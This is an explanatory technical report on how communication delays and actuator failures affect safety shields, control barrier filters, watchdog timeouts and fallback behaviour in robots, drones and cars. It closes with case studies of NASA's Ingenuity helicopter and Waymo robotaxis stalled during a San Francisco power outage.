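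Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in *Towards Responsible AI* that being far from danger doesn't guarantee safety when information arrives late. For any delay, there are games in which an accident is arbitrarily many steps away but the machine can't be sure of avoiding it. In other games, danger is close, but the surroundings have only one possible move at each step, so a machine that remembers its own commands can calculate exactly where everything is and cope with any delay.

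When the shield has several safe replacements for a command, it can choose the one that leaves the machine the most steps away from danger or the one that lets the machine tolerate the longest delay. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' tests, the two rules usually picked the same command. The first rule needs less computation for long delays.

### Tests in a driving simulator

The team tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driver program they had modified to drive recklessly. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing and the shielded car received late information about the other one. The team varied the cars' positions and speeds, and the shield avoided a collision every time. With longer delays it braked earlier. It also switched on and off repeatedly, because it prepared for dangerous moves that the other car often didn't make.

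In the other scenario, pedestrians could move 1 m in any direction during each 0.5 s step. The shield had to keep the car at or below 2 m/s whenever it was within 5 m of a pedestrian who was closer to the crosswalk than the car was. The car never broke this rule, but it occasionally reached a state for which the shield had no safe command, and the guarantee did not apply at those moments. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute these states to rounding in their model, which divides the car's position into steps of 2 m and its speed into steps of 1 m/s.

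The calculation took much longer as the delay grew:

| Delay | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.5 s) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 2 steps (1 s) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps (1.5 s) | 167 s | 119 s |

Each extra step of delay multiplies the computation time by about 3.5. If this growth continued, the shield for two cars would take about 12 days to compute for a delay of ten steps. The half-second control step keeps the number of delay steps small here. With steps of 20 ms, a delay of 1.5 s would be 75 steps instead of three. But long steps also overstate short delays, because a delay of 100 ms counts as half a second.

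Delay also reduces how much useful work a shielded machine does. In a simpler test, a robot on a grid collected treasures while a child chased it. Over 2,000 moves, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps, and interventions rose from 91 to 122. The robot had to stay further away from the child's last known position.

### When the delay is random

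A shield built for the worst case treats every measurement as though it had the longest possible delay. Narasimhan and colleagues use probabilities instead, and their small car checks the age of the information behind each command. Their shield runs on the car, so it has a record of which commands the car accepted. Lost commands therefore don't add to the shield's uncertainty, although a weak motor still would.

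As before, the age of the car's information rises by one step when no command arrives. When one arrives, the age stays the same or falls, reaching zero if the command is based on the current observation. The model assigns each possible new age a probability that depends on the present age, so it can represent runs of long delays. The team estimated these probabilities from recordings of Wi-Fi delays.

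Each state in the model contains the last known situation, the commands since then and the current delay. With |S| situations, |A| possible commands and a maximum delay of m steps, the model has at most

|S| · (|A| + 1)^m · (m + 1)

states. The extra 1 stands for a placeholder that fills unused positions in the list of commands. In a simulated car-following task with 484 situations, five commands and a maximum delay of three steps, the formula gives 418,176. The actual model needed only 75,504, because the placeholders always come at the end of the list. With a maximum delay of ten steps, even this smaller count would be 5.9 billion.

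The main part of the shield calculation took 34 seconds for the car-following task and 66 minutes for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid, a task with almost 1.3 million states.

#### Safe commands and safe journeys

Narasimhan and colleagues' shield rates each command by the probability that the machine never enters an unsafe state if the best possible commands follow. It blocks commands whose probability is below a threshold. If no command reaches the threshold, the shield allows only the safest one.

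The shield applies this threshold to each action separately, so the probability of completing a whole journey safely can be lower than the threshold. In a simplified version of an example by Cano Córdoba, a robot can either wait, which is completely safe, or attempt a shortcut. Each attempt causes a crash 10% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to the same choice. With a threshold of 90%, the shield allows every attempt, because the robot has a 90% chance of staying safe if it waits from then on. But a policy that makes ten attempts avoids a crash only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that keeps trying will eventually crash.

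Narasimhan and colleagues solve this by calculating the safety of the actual policy and the shield together. They raise the threshold in small steps until the combination reaches the desired probability of safety. In the example, a threshold just above 90% blocks the shortcut and makes the robot safe. They prove that this search always succeeds if some policy could achieve the desired probability. When a person controls the machine unpredictably, they assume that the person always chooses the most dangerous command the shield allows.

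The model counts a violation only if the unsafe state becomes the latest observation, so it can miss some violations. When the delay drops from two steps to zero, the model skips two states, and a car that was too close only during those steps would count as safe. This matters less for crashes if the model treats them as permanent, because later observations would still show them.

#### A car on congested Wi-Fi

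The team also tested the shield on a physical one-tenth-scale car, which had to follow another car as quickly as possible without coming closer than 0.2 m. The following car sent laser measurements over Wi-Fi to a remote computer, which returned the commands. The model used delays of zero, one or two steps of 100 ms, and the threshold for each command was 95%.

The car broke the 0.2 m limit without the shield but not with it. With the shield, its average distance was less than 1.25 m during the first ten seconds, when the delay was below 100 ms. When the delay rose to about 200 ms, the car dropped back to around 1.5 m.

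A second shield used only the maximum delay and treated all information as that old. It also kept the car outside the limit, but at a greater distance. A good model of the network can therefore improve performance without breaking the safety rule, as long as the network behaves as it did in the recordings.

### Filtering a predicted state

Tables of states become impractical for machines with many continuously changing quantities. A control barrier function works with a formula instead. The function h measures the safety margin, so it is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For a controller that works in steps, a common condition is

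h(next state) ≥ γ · h(present state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.6, a margin of 10 m can shrink to 6 m in one step and to 3.6 m in the next, but it can never become negative. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does.

If commands take effect late, the command the filter is checking doesn't affect the next state. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the commands already sent to predict the machine's state when the new command takes effect. It applies a similar condition to this predicted state and adds a margin for prediction errors.

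Their example is a car travelling at 20 m/s behind another at 14 m/s, with commands that take effect after 1.2 s. The required gap consists of 1.8 s of travel (36 m), the distance needed to brake to the other car's speed (9.2 m) and another 3 m, or 48.2 m in total. Suppose the gap is now 55 m and the commands already sent keep the speed constant. The gap then shrinks by 6 m every second, and the filter's result depends on the delay it assumes:

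| Assumed delay | Predicted gap | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 m | 6.8 m |
| 0.6 s | 51.4 m | 3.2 m |
| 1.2 s (correct) | 47.8 m | −0.4 m |

When the filter uses the correct delay, it calculates that the car will break the limit before any new command can help, so it should have intervened earlier. The proof therefore holds only if the commands already sent keep the machine safe until the filter's first command takes effect.

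In simulation, the car broke both the distance limit and its acceleration limit when the filter ignored the delay. With an accurate prediction, the car stayed within both. When the team set the filter to assume a delay of 0.6 s instead of 1.2 s, the car broke the distance limit again. Adding the margin for prediction errors prevented this. The margin is largest near the limit, so it hardly restricts the car when the gap is wide. If the prediction error has a larger effect than the margin allows for, the proof still bounds how far the car can go beyond the limit.

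The distance rule may also require harder braking than the car's limit allows, so no command can satisfy both. Delay makes this conflict more likely because a late correction has to be stronger. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition for checking whether a suitable command always exists.

The car in front keeps a constant speed in the simulation, which leaves out one of the main difficulties of following another car. If it braked at 1.96 m/s² during the 1.2 s delay, the gap would shrink by 1.4 m more than predicted.

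#### Looking further ahead

Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, propose a filter for machines whose delay nobody has measured. It looks several steps ahead and assumes that the command stays the same throughout. One of their simulated machines has a speed limit of 0.5 and a delay of one step that the filter's model leaves out. With γ = 0.6, and a controller that always accelerates as much as the filter allows, the speeds are:

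| Step | Filter looks one step ahead | Filter looks three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The filter that looks one step ahead allows an acceleration of 0.2 twice, because the first has not yet changed the speed when the filter checks the second. A filter that looks three steps ahead initially allows only a third of that acceleration, and the speed then approaches the limit without crossing it. This is much like lowering the gain of the robot arm that corrected too late.

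In the paper's simulations, the machine also broke its limits when the filter looked one step ahead and kept them when it looked three steps ahead. In another simulation, an aircraft with two rotors had to tilt before it could accelerate sideways, and the filter's model left this out. The aircraft broke its limits when the filter looked 40 ms ahead, but kept them when the filter looked 100 ms ahead for horizontal movement and 400 ms for vertical movement.

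Looking further ahead than the delay isn't always enough, though. With γ = 0.2, a filter that looks two steps ahead would allow the same accelerations as in the table's first column of speeds, and the machine would again reach 0.52. The method also assumes a constant command, while the real controller chooses a new one at every step, as Paredes Salazar and colleagues point out.

### Choosing when to communicate

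A controller can also reduce its use of the network by sending fewer commands. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that output both a command and the time until the next update. The actuator holds the command until then. A safety filter predicts how far the machine will have tipped by then. If the angle would be too large, the filter switches to a conventional backup controller and shortens the wait to the minimum of 40 or 50 ms.

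In simulation, the learned policies waited longer between updates than a conventional rule that calculates a safe waiting time:

| Simulated machine | Conventional rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.20 s | 0.40 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.21 s | 0.32 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.08 s | 0.29 s |

These are averages. A conventional controller that updated at fixed intervals equal to these averages lost control of all three machines within a few seconds. The policies could wait longer on average between updates because they updated often when the machine began to tip and less often when it was balanced.

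The filter also improved what the policies learned. Without it, the pendulum's average wait between updates fell from 0.39 to 0.27 s, and the other two machines also needed more frequent updates. Policies trained with a penalty for unsafe predictions instead of the filter also waited less between updates, and their rate of safety violations reached 35% on the quadrotor.

But fewer updates made the machines much less steady. By the paper's measure of movement over a whole run, the pendulum swung about 23 times as much with learned timing as with the conventional rule. It stayed upright, but swings that large might be unacceptable on a robot working near people.

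The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than the results suggest. It covers only the backup controller on a simplified model of the machine, and it doesn't prove that the angle always stays below the filter's limit. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, the proof fails at the chosen minimum waiting time. In tests, the learned policy still flew the quadrotor with an average wait of 0.30 s and never triggered the filter.

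These tests varied the machines' mass and added disturbances, but did not include late or lost updates. If a policy sets a 0.4 s wait and the next update is 0.1 s late, the actuator holds its command for 0.5 s, although the filter checked only the first 0.4 s. On a real network, the filter would have to check every waiting time plus the longest expected delay.

### When an assumption is false

A shield that interferes as little as possible also waits as long as possible before it intervenes. That is good for performance, but it leaves no spare distance if an assumption is wrong. For a car at 10 m/s in the 2 m/s² model, the consequences could be:

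| Assumption | What happens instead | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| At most one acceleration command is queued | Two are queued | The car needs 47 m to stop instead of 35.5 m |
| Pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s | One runs at 4 m/s | After 1.5 s, the pedestrian can be 6 m from the last known position instead of 3 m |
| The brakes slow the car by 2 m/s every second | They manage half of that | After 25 m, the car is still moving at 7 m/s |

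When the delay exceeds its limit, the shield's prediction may not include the car's actual state, yet the shield continues to approve commands as though they were safe. An incomplete model of other road users has the same effect even if every message arrives on time.

If the delay stays within the limit but the assumed probabilities are wrong, the calculated level of safety fails first. Suppose a designer records Wi-Fi delays in a quiet building and then uses the shield in a crowded one. Long delays become more common, so the true risk of an accident can be higher than the calculated risk even though the shield appears to work as before.

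Weak or dead actuators are worse than late information because they also undermine the shield's corrections. A shield can only replace one command with another, so a command to brake has no effect if the brakes are dead. None of the proofs above covers an actuator that fails while the machine is running.

Designers can build in some protection by using a pessimistic model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately underestimated their car's braking and overestimated its acceleration. If designers planned for half-strength brakes, the assumed stopping distance at 10 m/s would double to 50 m, so the car would have to drive more slowly or keep much further back. Designers can also prepare a separate shield for each likely fault and switch when a detector identifies one, but the detection time adds to the delay.

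An unusual rise in interventions can warn operators that the model no longer fits the machine, because some errors cause more interventions before they cause an accident. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart-pole machine 30% lighter than its model, their filter took over in about 14% of decisions and the average waiting time fell by 37%. The pole stayed up, whereas the conventional timing rule failed.

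The machine can also check whether each measured state is among those the shield computed as possible for that time. If it isn't, at least one assumption is false and the guarantee no longer applies, so a backup controller should take over. But with a delay of 1.5 s, a car at 10 m/s travels 15 m before this check can reveal the problem.

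## What should the machine do when commands stop arriving or an actuator stops working?

When commands stop arriving, the machine should detect this with its own timer and start a simple behaviour that needs neither the network nor the policy. For many ground robots, this means braking. But a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air, and a car may be in more danger stopped on a motorway than moving. If an actuator has failed, the fallback also has to work without that actuator.

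### A timer on the machine

A heartbeat is a short message that the controller sends at a fixed interval to show that it is still working. Regular commands can serve the same purpose. A watchdog is a timer that restarts with every heartbeat and triggers the fallback if it reaches a set limit, called the timeout.

The watchdog timer has to run on the machine, because a remote controller can't send a stop command over a broken link. On Spot, a four-legged robot, these timers follow the robot's own clock, according to Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*. If the policy also runs on board, the watchdog needs its own processor, or at least its own protected program, because one crash could otherwise stop both.

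A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. In the user-forum thread *Offboard mode is not dropped*, a PX4 user reported that a drone flew straight on instead of returning home after the program supplying its target positions crashed. The user found that a software library between the program and the autopilot kept resending the last position every 0.05 s, so the autopilot could not detect the crash.

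On Spot, resending an old heartbeat doesn't restart the timer. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that each reply from the robot contains a new number. To restart the timer, the next heartbeat must return that number with every binary digit flipped. But a separate heartbeat program could still answer correctly after the policy has crashed, so the controller should send a heartbeat only when the policy has computed a new action from a recent observation.

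### How long can the machine wait?

The timeout depends on how much clear space the machine has. Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s with 3 m clear ahead, brakes at 2 m/s² and holds its last speed command when messages stop. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, v² / (2a), it needs 1 m to stop. That leaves 2 m, which the robot covers in 1 s. If the brakes take 0.2 s to act, the timeout may be at most 0.8 s. In general, with D for the clear distance and t_b for the time the brakes need to act,

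timeout ≤ (D − v² / (2a)) / v − t_b

Speed has a large effect, because a faster robot needs more room to stop and also uses up the rest sooner:

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Longest timeout with 3 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.25 m | 2.55 s |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1 m | 0.8 s |
| 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2.25 m | 0.05 s |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² (weakened brakes) | 2 m | 0.3 s |

Above about 3.1 m/s, no timeout is short enough.

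The formula assumes that the 3 m are still clear when the last command arrives. If that command relied on a camera image that was 100 ms old, the robot has already used up 100 ms. If the robot checks its timer only every 50 ms, it may detect the timeout 50 ms late. Together, these delays reduce the limit from 0.8 to 0.65 s.

The limit also depends on whether the last command set a speed or an acceleration. If it set an acceleration of 1 m/s², the robot gets faster while no new command arrives, and the limit falls from 0.8 s to about 0.38 s.

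### False stops

A short timeout makes the machine stop when the only fault is a few missing messages. An ABB motor drive manual therefore recommends a timeout of at least three times the interval between messages. For a heartbeat sent every 100 ms, that is at least 300 ms.

Suppose 2% of these heartbeats go missing, each independently of the others. Three in a row would then go missing about once every three and a half hours. A timeout of 0.8 s, which is reached only after eight in a row go missing, would cause a false stop about once in 126,000 years.

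Suppose instead that the link fails completely for one second in every 50. The average loss is still 2%, but both timeouts now stop the robot 72 times an hour. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so designers should base the estimate on recorded gaps between messages. The miniature car described earlier, for instance, had gaps of up to about a second between images.

If the longest normal gap exceeds the longest safe timeout, the robot can slow down before it stops. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and starts braking to 1 m/s after 0.3 s without a heartbeat. It reaches the lower speed at 1.0 s, after 1.75 m, and can then wait until 1.8 s before it has to begin the final stop. It would get through the one-second outages without stopping and travel no more than 3 m.

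### Settings on three machines

Published settings vary widely because the machines move differently and their makers expect different networks:

| Machine | Expected message | Timeout | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | One command every millisecond | 20 missing commands in a row, about 20 ms | Stops with an error |
| PX4 drone under external control | At least two a second | The user sets it | Switches to a flight mode that the user chose, such as Return or Land |
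| Spot's stop heartbeat | The user sets the interval | The user sets it, up to 65,530 s for the main heartbeat | Turns off motor power |

Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* allows a total of 1 ms for the network round trip, the controller's computation and the arm's own processing. A command that misses this limit counts as lost. Until the 20th loss, the arm fills each gap by continuing its motion with the same acceleration if the controller sends movements, or by repeating the last torques if it sends torques. Twenty losses in a row last 20 ms, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 2 cm.

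Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* notes that a slow computer can trigger the stop as easily as a bad network. A policy with 20 ms control steps is far too slow to supply these commands, so a faster program has to fill in the commands between the policy's actions. The 20-command limit then applies to the faster program. If that program keeps sending commands after the policy crashes, the limit won't stop the arm, so the link between the two programs needs its own watchdog.

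According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, an external computer has to send heartbeats for more than a second before PX4 lets it fly the drone. If the heartbeats later fall below two a second, PX4 takes over after a timeout. With ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, the heartbeat and the target are separate messages. A drone can therefore hold its position after receiving the target only once, but it can also keep following an outdated target for as long as the heartbeats continue.

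Spot's upper limit of 65,530 s is more than 18 hours, so a setting can be valid and still offer no practical protection. Since software version 3.3, Spot can also operate without the stop heartbeat. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends, as a second safeguard, that programs send short-lived commands and keep renewing them, so that the robot stops by itself if the program fails.

#### Mild responses first

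Both PX4 and Spot can respond in stages, so a false alarm usually causes only a short pause. After most failures, PX4 first holds the drone in place for a set time so that the connection may recover or a pilot may take over. If neither happens, the drone returns, lands or does whatever else the user has chosen. In an example for Spot, the robot records the loss after 10 s, starts to walk back along its route after 15 s, turns off its motors after 25 s and shuts down completely after 60 s.

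The wait before the first stage still has to be short. When a pilot's remote control loses its connection, PX4 keeps flying with the last stick position until the timeout.

PX4's development version also stages its response by distance. A drone can hold position when it reaches an inner boundary and end the flight only if it crosses an outer one. PX4 recommends a gap between the boundaries of at least v² / (2a), where v is the drone's highest speed and a is its acceleration limit, plus allowances for wind, position errors and the time the drone needs to tilt.

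### Choosing a fallback

A good fallback leaves the machine in a state that it can maintain without further commands. Which state that is depends on the machine and its surroundings:

| Machine | Usual fallback | When it can be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Brake and stay put | On a railway crossing or in front of an emergency exit |
| Robot arm | Hold position | When the arm is pressing on a person |
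| Legged robot | Sit down, then turn off the motors | On stairs |
| Quadrotor | Hover, return or land | Over water or with a nearly empty battery |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle, then return or land | Close to hills or buildings |
| Road vehicle | Pull over and stop | On a road with no safe place to stop |

Turning off the motors is often not the safest response. Spot drops to the ground when its motor power ends abruptly, so Boston Dynamics recommends the option in which it sits down first. PX4's kill switch stops all the motors at once, so a drone in flight falls. The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds, but a drone falling from 20 m hits the ground in about two seconds.

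If a robot arm's joints go limp, a trapped person can push the arm away, but a raised arm can fall on someone. Joints that hold their position keep the arm from falling, but they also keep a trapped person from pushing it away. The Franka arm has a hand-held device that disconnects the arm from its control unit, and the joints then hold their position. Franka Robotics' *Setting Up the Robot System and Network for FCI* warns that the device is not an emergency stop.

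Stopping also takes space. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users of the company's four-legged robot to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. A car needs far more room, and stopping in its lane exposes it to the traffic behind, as stalled robotaxis have shown. Pulling over is usually better, but it requires working steering, a view of the next lane and enough power to reach the roadside.

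If several things fail at once, the machine also needs a rule for choosing between their fallbacks. PX4 ranks its responses by severity and picks the most severe one. If one lost connection calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands. This rule is easy to predict, but the ranking doesn't depend on the surroundings, so the drone would land even over a lake.

### When the fallback needs the part that failed

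Designers have to check every fallback against every likely fault. An electric vehicle whose brakes have failed may still be able to slow down with its drive motors. Some robots have brakes that a spring closes and electric power holds open, so a power failure applies them automatically.

Fallbacks depend on sensors as well. When a PX4 drone on an autonomous flight loses its position estimate, it tries three responses in order:

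1. Return, which needs a valid global position and a known home position.
2. Land, which needs at least a local position estimate.
3. Descend, which needs no position estimate but lets the drone drift with the wind.

A quadrotor that has lost a rotor may be unable to return even with a perfect position estimate. It spins, and its remaining rotors have to work much harder, so landing nearby is usually better.

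A plane with lifting rotors can switch to them if its forward propeller or a control surface fails. The PX4 autopilot makes this switch automatically and then avoids returning to forward flight, because the next attempt would probably fail too. But hovering uses much more energy than forward flight, so the aircraft has far less range. PX4 also lets users block the switch at high altitude, where a long descent on the lifting rotors could drain the battery.

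The most independent fallbacks share almost nothing with the normal controls. PX4 supports a separate device that can trigger a parachute. According to its manual, ASTM F3322-18, an industry standard for drone parachutes, requires such a device. A parachute works without motors, but it needs enough height to open, and the wind determines where the drone lands.

The safest time to discover a dead actuator is before the machine moves. After the pilot switches on the motors, PX4's development version can check whether every motor starts to spin and turn them all off if one doesn't. A false alarm at this point only delays the take-off. In flight, shutting everything down by mistake would destroy a healthy drone, and PX4 leaves that response off by default.

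### An unverified controller with a simple backup

The Simplex architecture covers a case that a watchdog misses, in which the policy keeps sending commands but they are bad. It has three parts: an unverified controller that normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the neural network. The backup takes over for a while, whereas a shield corrects individual commands.

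Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, built such a system for a one-tenth-scale racing car. They tried four learned controllers, two trained to imitate recorded driving and two trained with reinforcement learning. The controllers only steered the car, which ran at a constant speed.

Twenty times a second, the monitor makes a forecast:

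1. It takes the car's present state and steering command and assumes that the command stays the same for the next second.
2. Using a model of the car's motion, it calculates a chain of boxes that together contain every position the car could reach in that second.
3. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, the monitor repeats the calculation with time steps half as long. This makes the boxes fit more tightly and can reveal a false alarm.
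4. If the overlap remains, a backup controller that steers towards open gaps takes over.

The learned controller has to produce safe commands for 25 control steps (1.25 s) before it regains control. Without this wait, the car could switch back and forth many times a second.

The car collided 93 times in 1,440 simulated runs. Fifty-three of these collisions happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the controllers that imitated recorded driving. The team had chosen a one-second forecast because the physical car could stop within that time at lower speeds. The car needed longer to stop in the simulator, which modelled friction differently, and a longer forecast eliminated those 53 collisions in later tests. A forecast that is long enough for one machine can therefore be too short for another with less grip.

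The physical car completed 80 runs without a collision on a track without obstacles, but the learned controllers drove only about 9 to 26% of the time. Most of the track was less than 1 m wide, and a car that holds its steering angle for a full second on such a track is usually forecast to hit a wall. The runs are therefore mainly evidence that the backup can drive safely.

Musau and colleagues did not formally verify their backup, so the monitor may switch at a point where the backup can no longer avoid a collision. They also ran the monitor on an ordinary operating system, which doesn't guarantee that a calculation finishes on time. With 25 ms allowed for each check, up to 0.07% of checks on the physical car finished late, or about one every 70 seconds at 20 checks a second.

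#### When the backup is unreliable too

*Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, by Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues, describes a small car driven by a neural network, with a backup controller that followed lane markings. The backup also made mistakes. It classified the track correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 test images, and it drove more safely than the network in curves but less safely on straight sections.

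They therefore blended the network's steering commands with the backup's. If the two differed by more than a threshold, the car slowed down and used 80% of the network's command plus 20% of the backup's. This reduced the number of times the car left the track by 40%, and a version with learned weights reduced it by 60%. Blending can't replace a true backup, however, because there is nothing to blend if the network stops responding.

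### Switching early enough

The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup's first command to take effect in time. The robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1 m to stop once the brakes act, but its measurement is 100 ms old, the next check may be 50 ms away, and the brakes take 200 ms to act. The robot travels 0.7 m during these 350 ms, so the monitor has to switch when the measured distance to the obstacle is 1.7 m. If it waits until the measured distance is 1 m, only 0.3 m remains when the brakes act, and the robot hits the obstacle at almost 1.7 m/s.

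A delay before the backup takes effect also uses up part of a fixed-length forecast. If the backup on Musau and colleagues' car needed 0.2 s to take effect, only 0.8 s of the one-second forecast would remain for stopping.

The switch also has to cancel queued commands. A robot that has just received an action chunk may have a second of movement stored, and the backup is useless if the motors keep executing the old commands. The backup needs current measurements from the moment it takes over. To avoid integral windup, it must not accumulate errors while another controller is controlling the machine.

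When the link recovers, delayed messages may arrive all at once. The machine should discard every command sent before the fallback and wait until the connection has been stable for a while. PX4 does part of this by requiring more than a second of heartbeats.

### What the rules require

Standards and laws mostly prescribe a safe outcome and leave the timeout to the manufacturer or operator. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, comes closest to prescribing a design. Its 2021 edition describes run-time assurance for functions too complex to verify in the usual way. As in a Simplex system, a monitor checks the complex function and switches to a simpler recovery function before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit.

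UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane while a driver remains available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop with braking of no more than 4 m/s². It must first give the driver at least ten seconds, during which it travels about 360 m at 130 km/h. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder. The regulation allows a car with such a failure to fall short of some requirements, but the system must still aim for a safe handover to the driver.

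Germany's remote-driving ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, requires a remotely driven vehicle to bring itself to a minimal-risk state if the connection fails. The vehicle therefore needs some automation, even though a person elsewhere normally does all the driving.

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most commercial flights with small drones. The pilot must check the control links before take-off and ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. The rule doesn't specify whether the drone should hover, return or land. Because the rule covers every cause of lost control, the pilot can't rely only on an automatic return after a lost radio link and must also consider where the drone would fall if a motor failed.

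## What has latency done in vehicles and robots already in use?

Delay has made a helicopter on Mars swing wildly and has left robotaxis blocking streets in San Francisco. The helicopter had a conventional controller, and the taxis were waiting for people to answer them, so neither case involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning reacting too late. Published delay figures for learned controllers come mainly from successful tests.

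### A helicopter with the wrong time

On 22 May 2021, NASA's helicopter Ingenuity was making its sixth flight on Mars, flying 10 m above the surface at about 4 m/s. Near the end of the first 150 m, it began to change speed and tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, traces the problem to a glitch that lost a single camera image.

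Ingenuity calculates its motion by adding up measurements of acceleration and rotation, and its controller adjusts the rotors 500 times a second. Small errors in these sums build up quickly, so a downward-facing camera corrects them 30 times a second. For each image, the software does the following:

1. It reads the timestamp to find out when the camera took the image.
2. It predicts where rocks and sand ripples from earlier images should appear at that time.
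3. It uses the difference between their predicted and actual places to correct the estimated position, speed and tilt.

About 54 seconds into the flight, the glitch dropped one image and gave all later ones inaccurate timestamps. The software then compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected for errors that didn't exist.

NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one image interval, or 33 ms, the helicopter would have moved 13 cm in that time. If it was also tilting at 30 degrees a second, its angle would have changed by 1 degree, which at a height of 10 m would have shifted the camera's view by another 17 cm. A false correction makes the controller tilt the helicopter, and the tilting makes the next comparison worse.

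An image that arrived late but with a correct timestamp would probably have done less harm. Sequence numbers on the images could have shown that one was missing.

The helicopter stayed in the air because its engineers had designed the controller to tolerate substantial errors, including timing errors. The rotors, actuators and power supply also had enough spare capacity for the violent corrections.

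A second design decision ended the oscillation. Ingenuity ignores its camera during the last part of a descent to keep its motion estimate smooth. Once it stopped using the mistimed images, it levelled out and landed safely within about 5 m of its target. The engineers hadn't chosen this rule to deal with bad timestamps, and NASA's account mentions no automatic detection of the fault. Ingenuity can fly without its camera only briefly before the errors in its motion estimate grow too large.

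### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests a remote employee's confirmation before proceeding, and it stands still until the answer comes.

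In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic signals during the first hours of a power outage in San Francisco. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than normal and answers took longer. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, nine minutes after the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026).

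Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for traffic jams and other ordinary causes, so it doesn't measure how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

Press reports of a March 2026 city hearing describe the retrieved cars differently. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that people had to move more than 60 cars. CBS News, in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, reports 63 cars stopped in intersections. These are probably the same cars, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. If so, some weren't in intersections, because Waymo's retrieval count includes cars parked out of the way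 of traffic.

#### The network and the queue

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 ms to staff in the United States and 250 ms to staff abroad. A round trip therefore takes roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Waymo repeated these figures in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey and explained that they exclude the time needed to assign, review and answer a request. It said that an answer normally takes seconds when those steps are included.

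Even the overseas connection would account for only half a second of a two-minute wait, though the figures are medians and Waymo has not published the network delay on the night of the outage. The number of available people matters much more. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Suppose all 70 can answer the same kind of request and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 280 cars after 14 minutes. The next car to send a request then waits two minutes, even though requests exceed what the staff can handle by only 14%.

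A power cut makes such a surge likely because every car in the area meets the same problem at once. Waymo plans its staffing using request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage, which can't predict events such as a substation fire.

#### Did the cars lose their connection?

Accounts differ on what stopped the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. According to CBS News, the cars lost contact when 5G failed, and most of them pulled over and parked. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection. Both problems could have occurred. The filing gives neither the number of requests nor the response times, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

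A lost connection and a late answer need different safeguards. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they can't maintain a stable connection. But when everyone who could answer is busy, the connection still works, so a watchdog that monitors only the connection won't trigger. The car also needs a time limit for receiving an answer.

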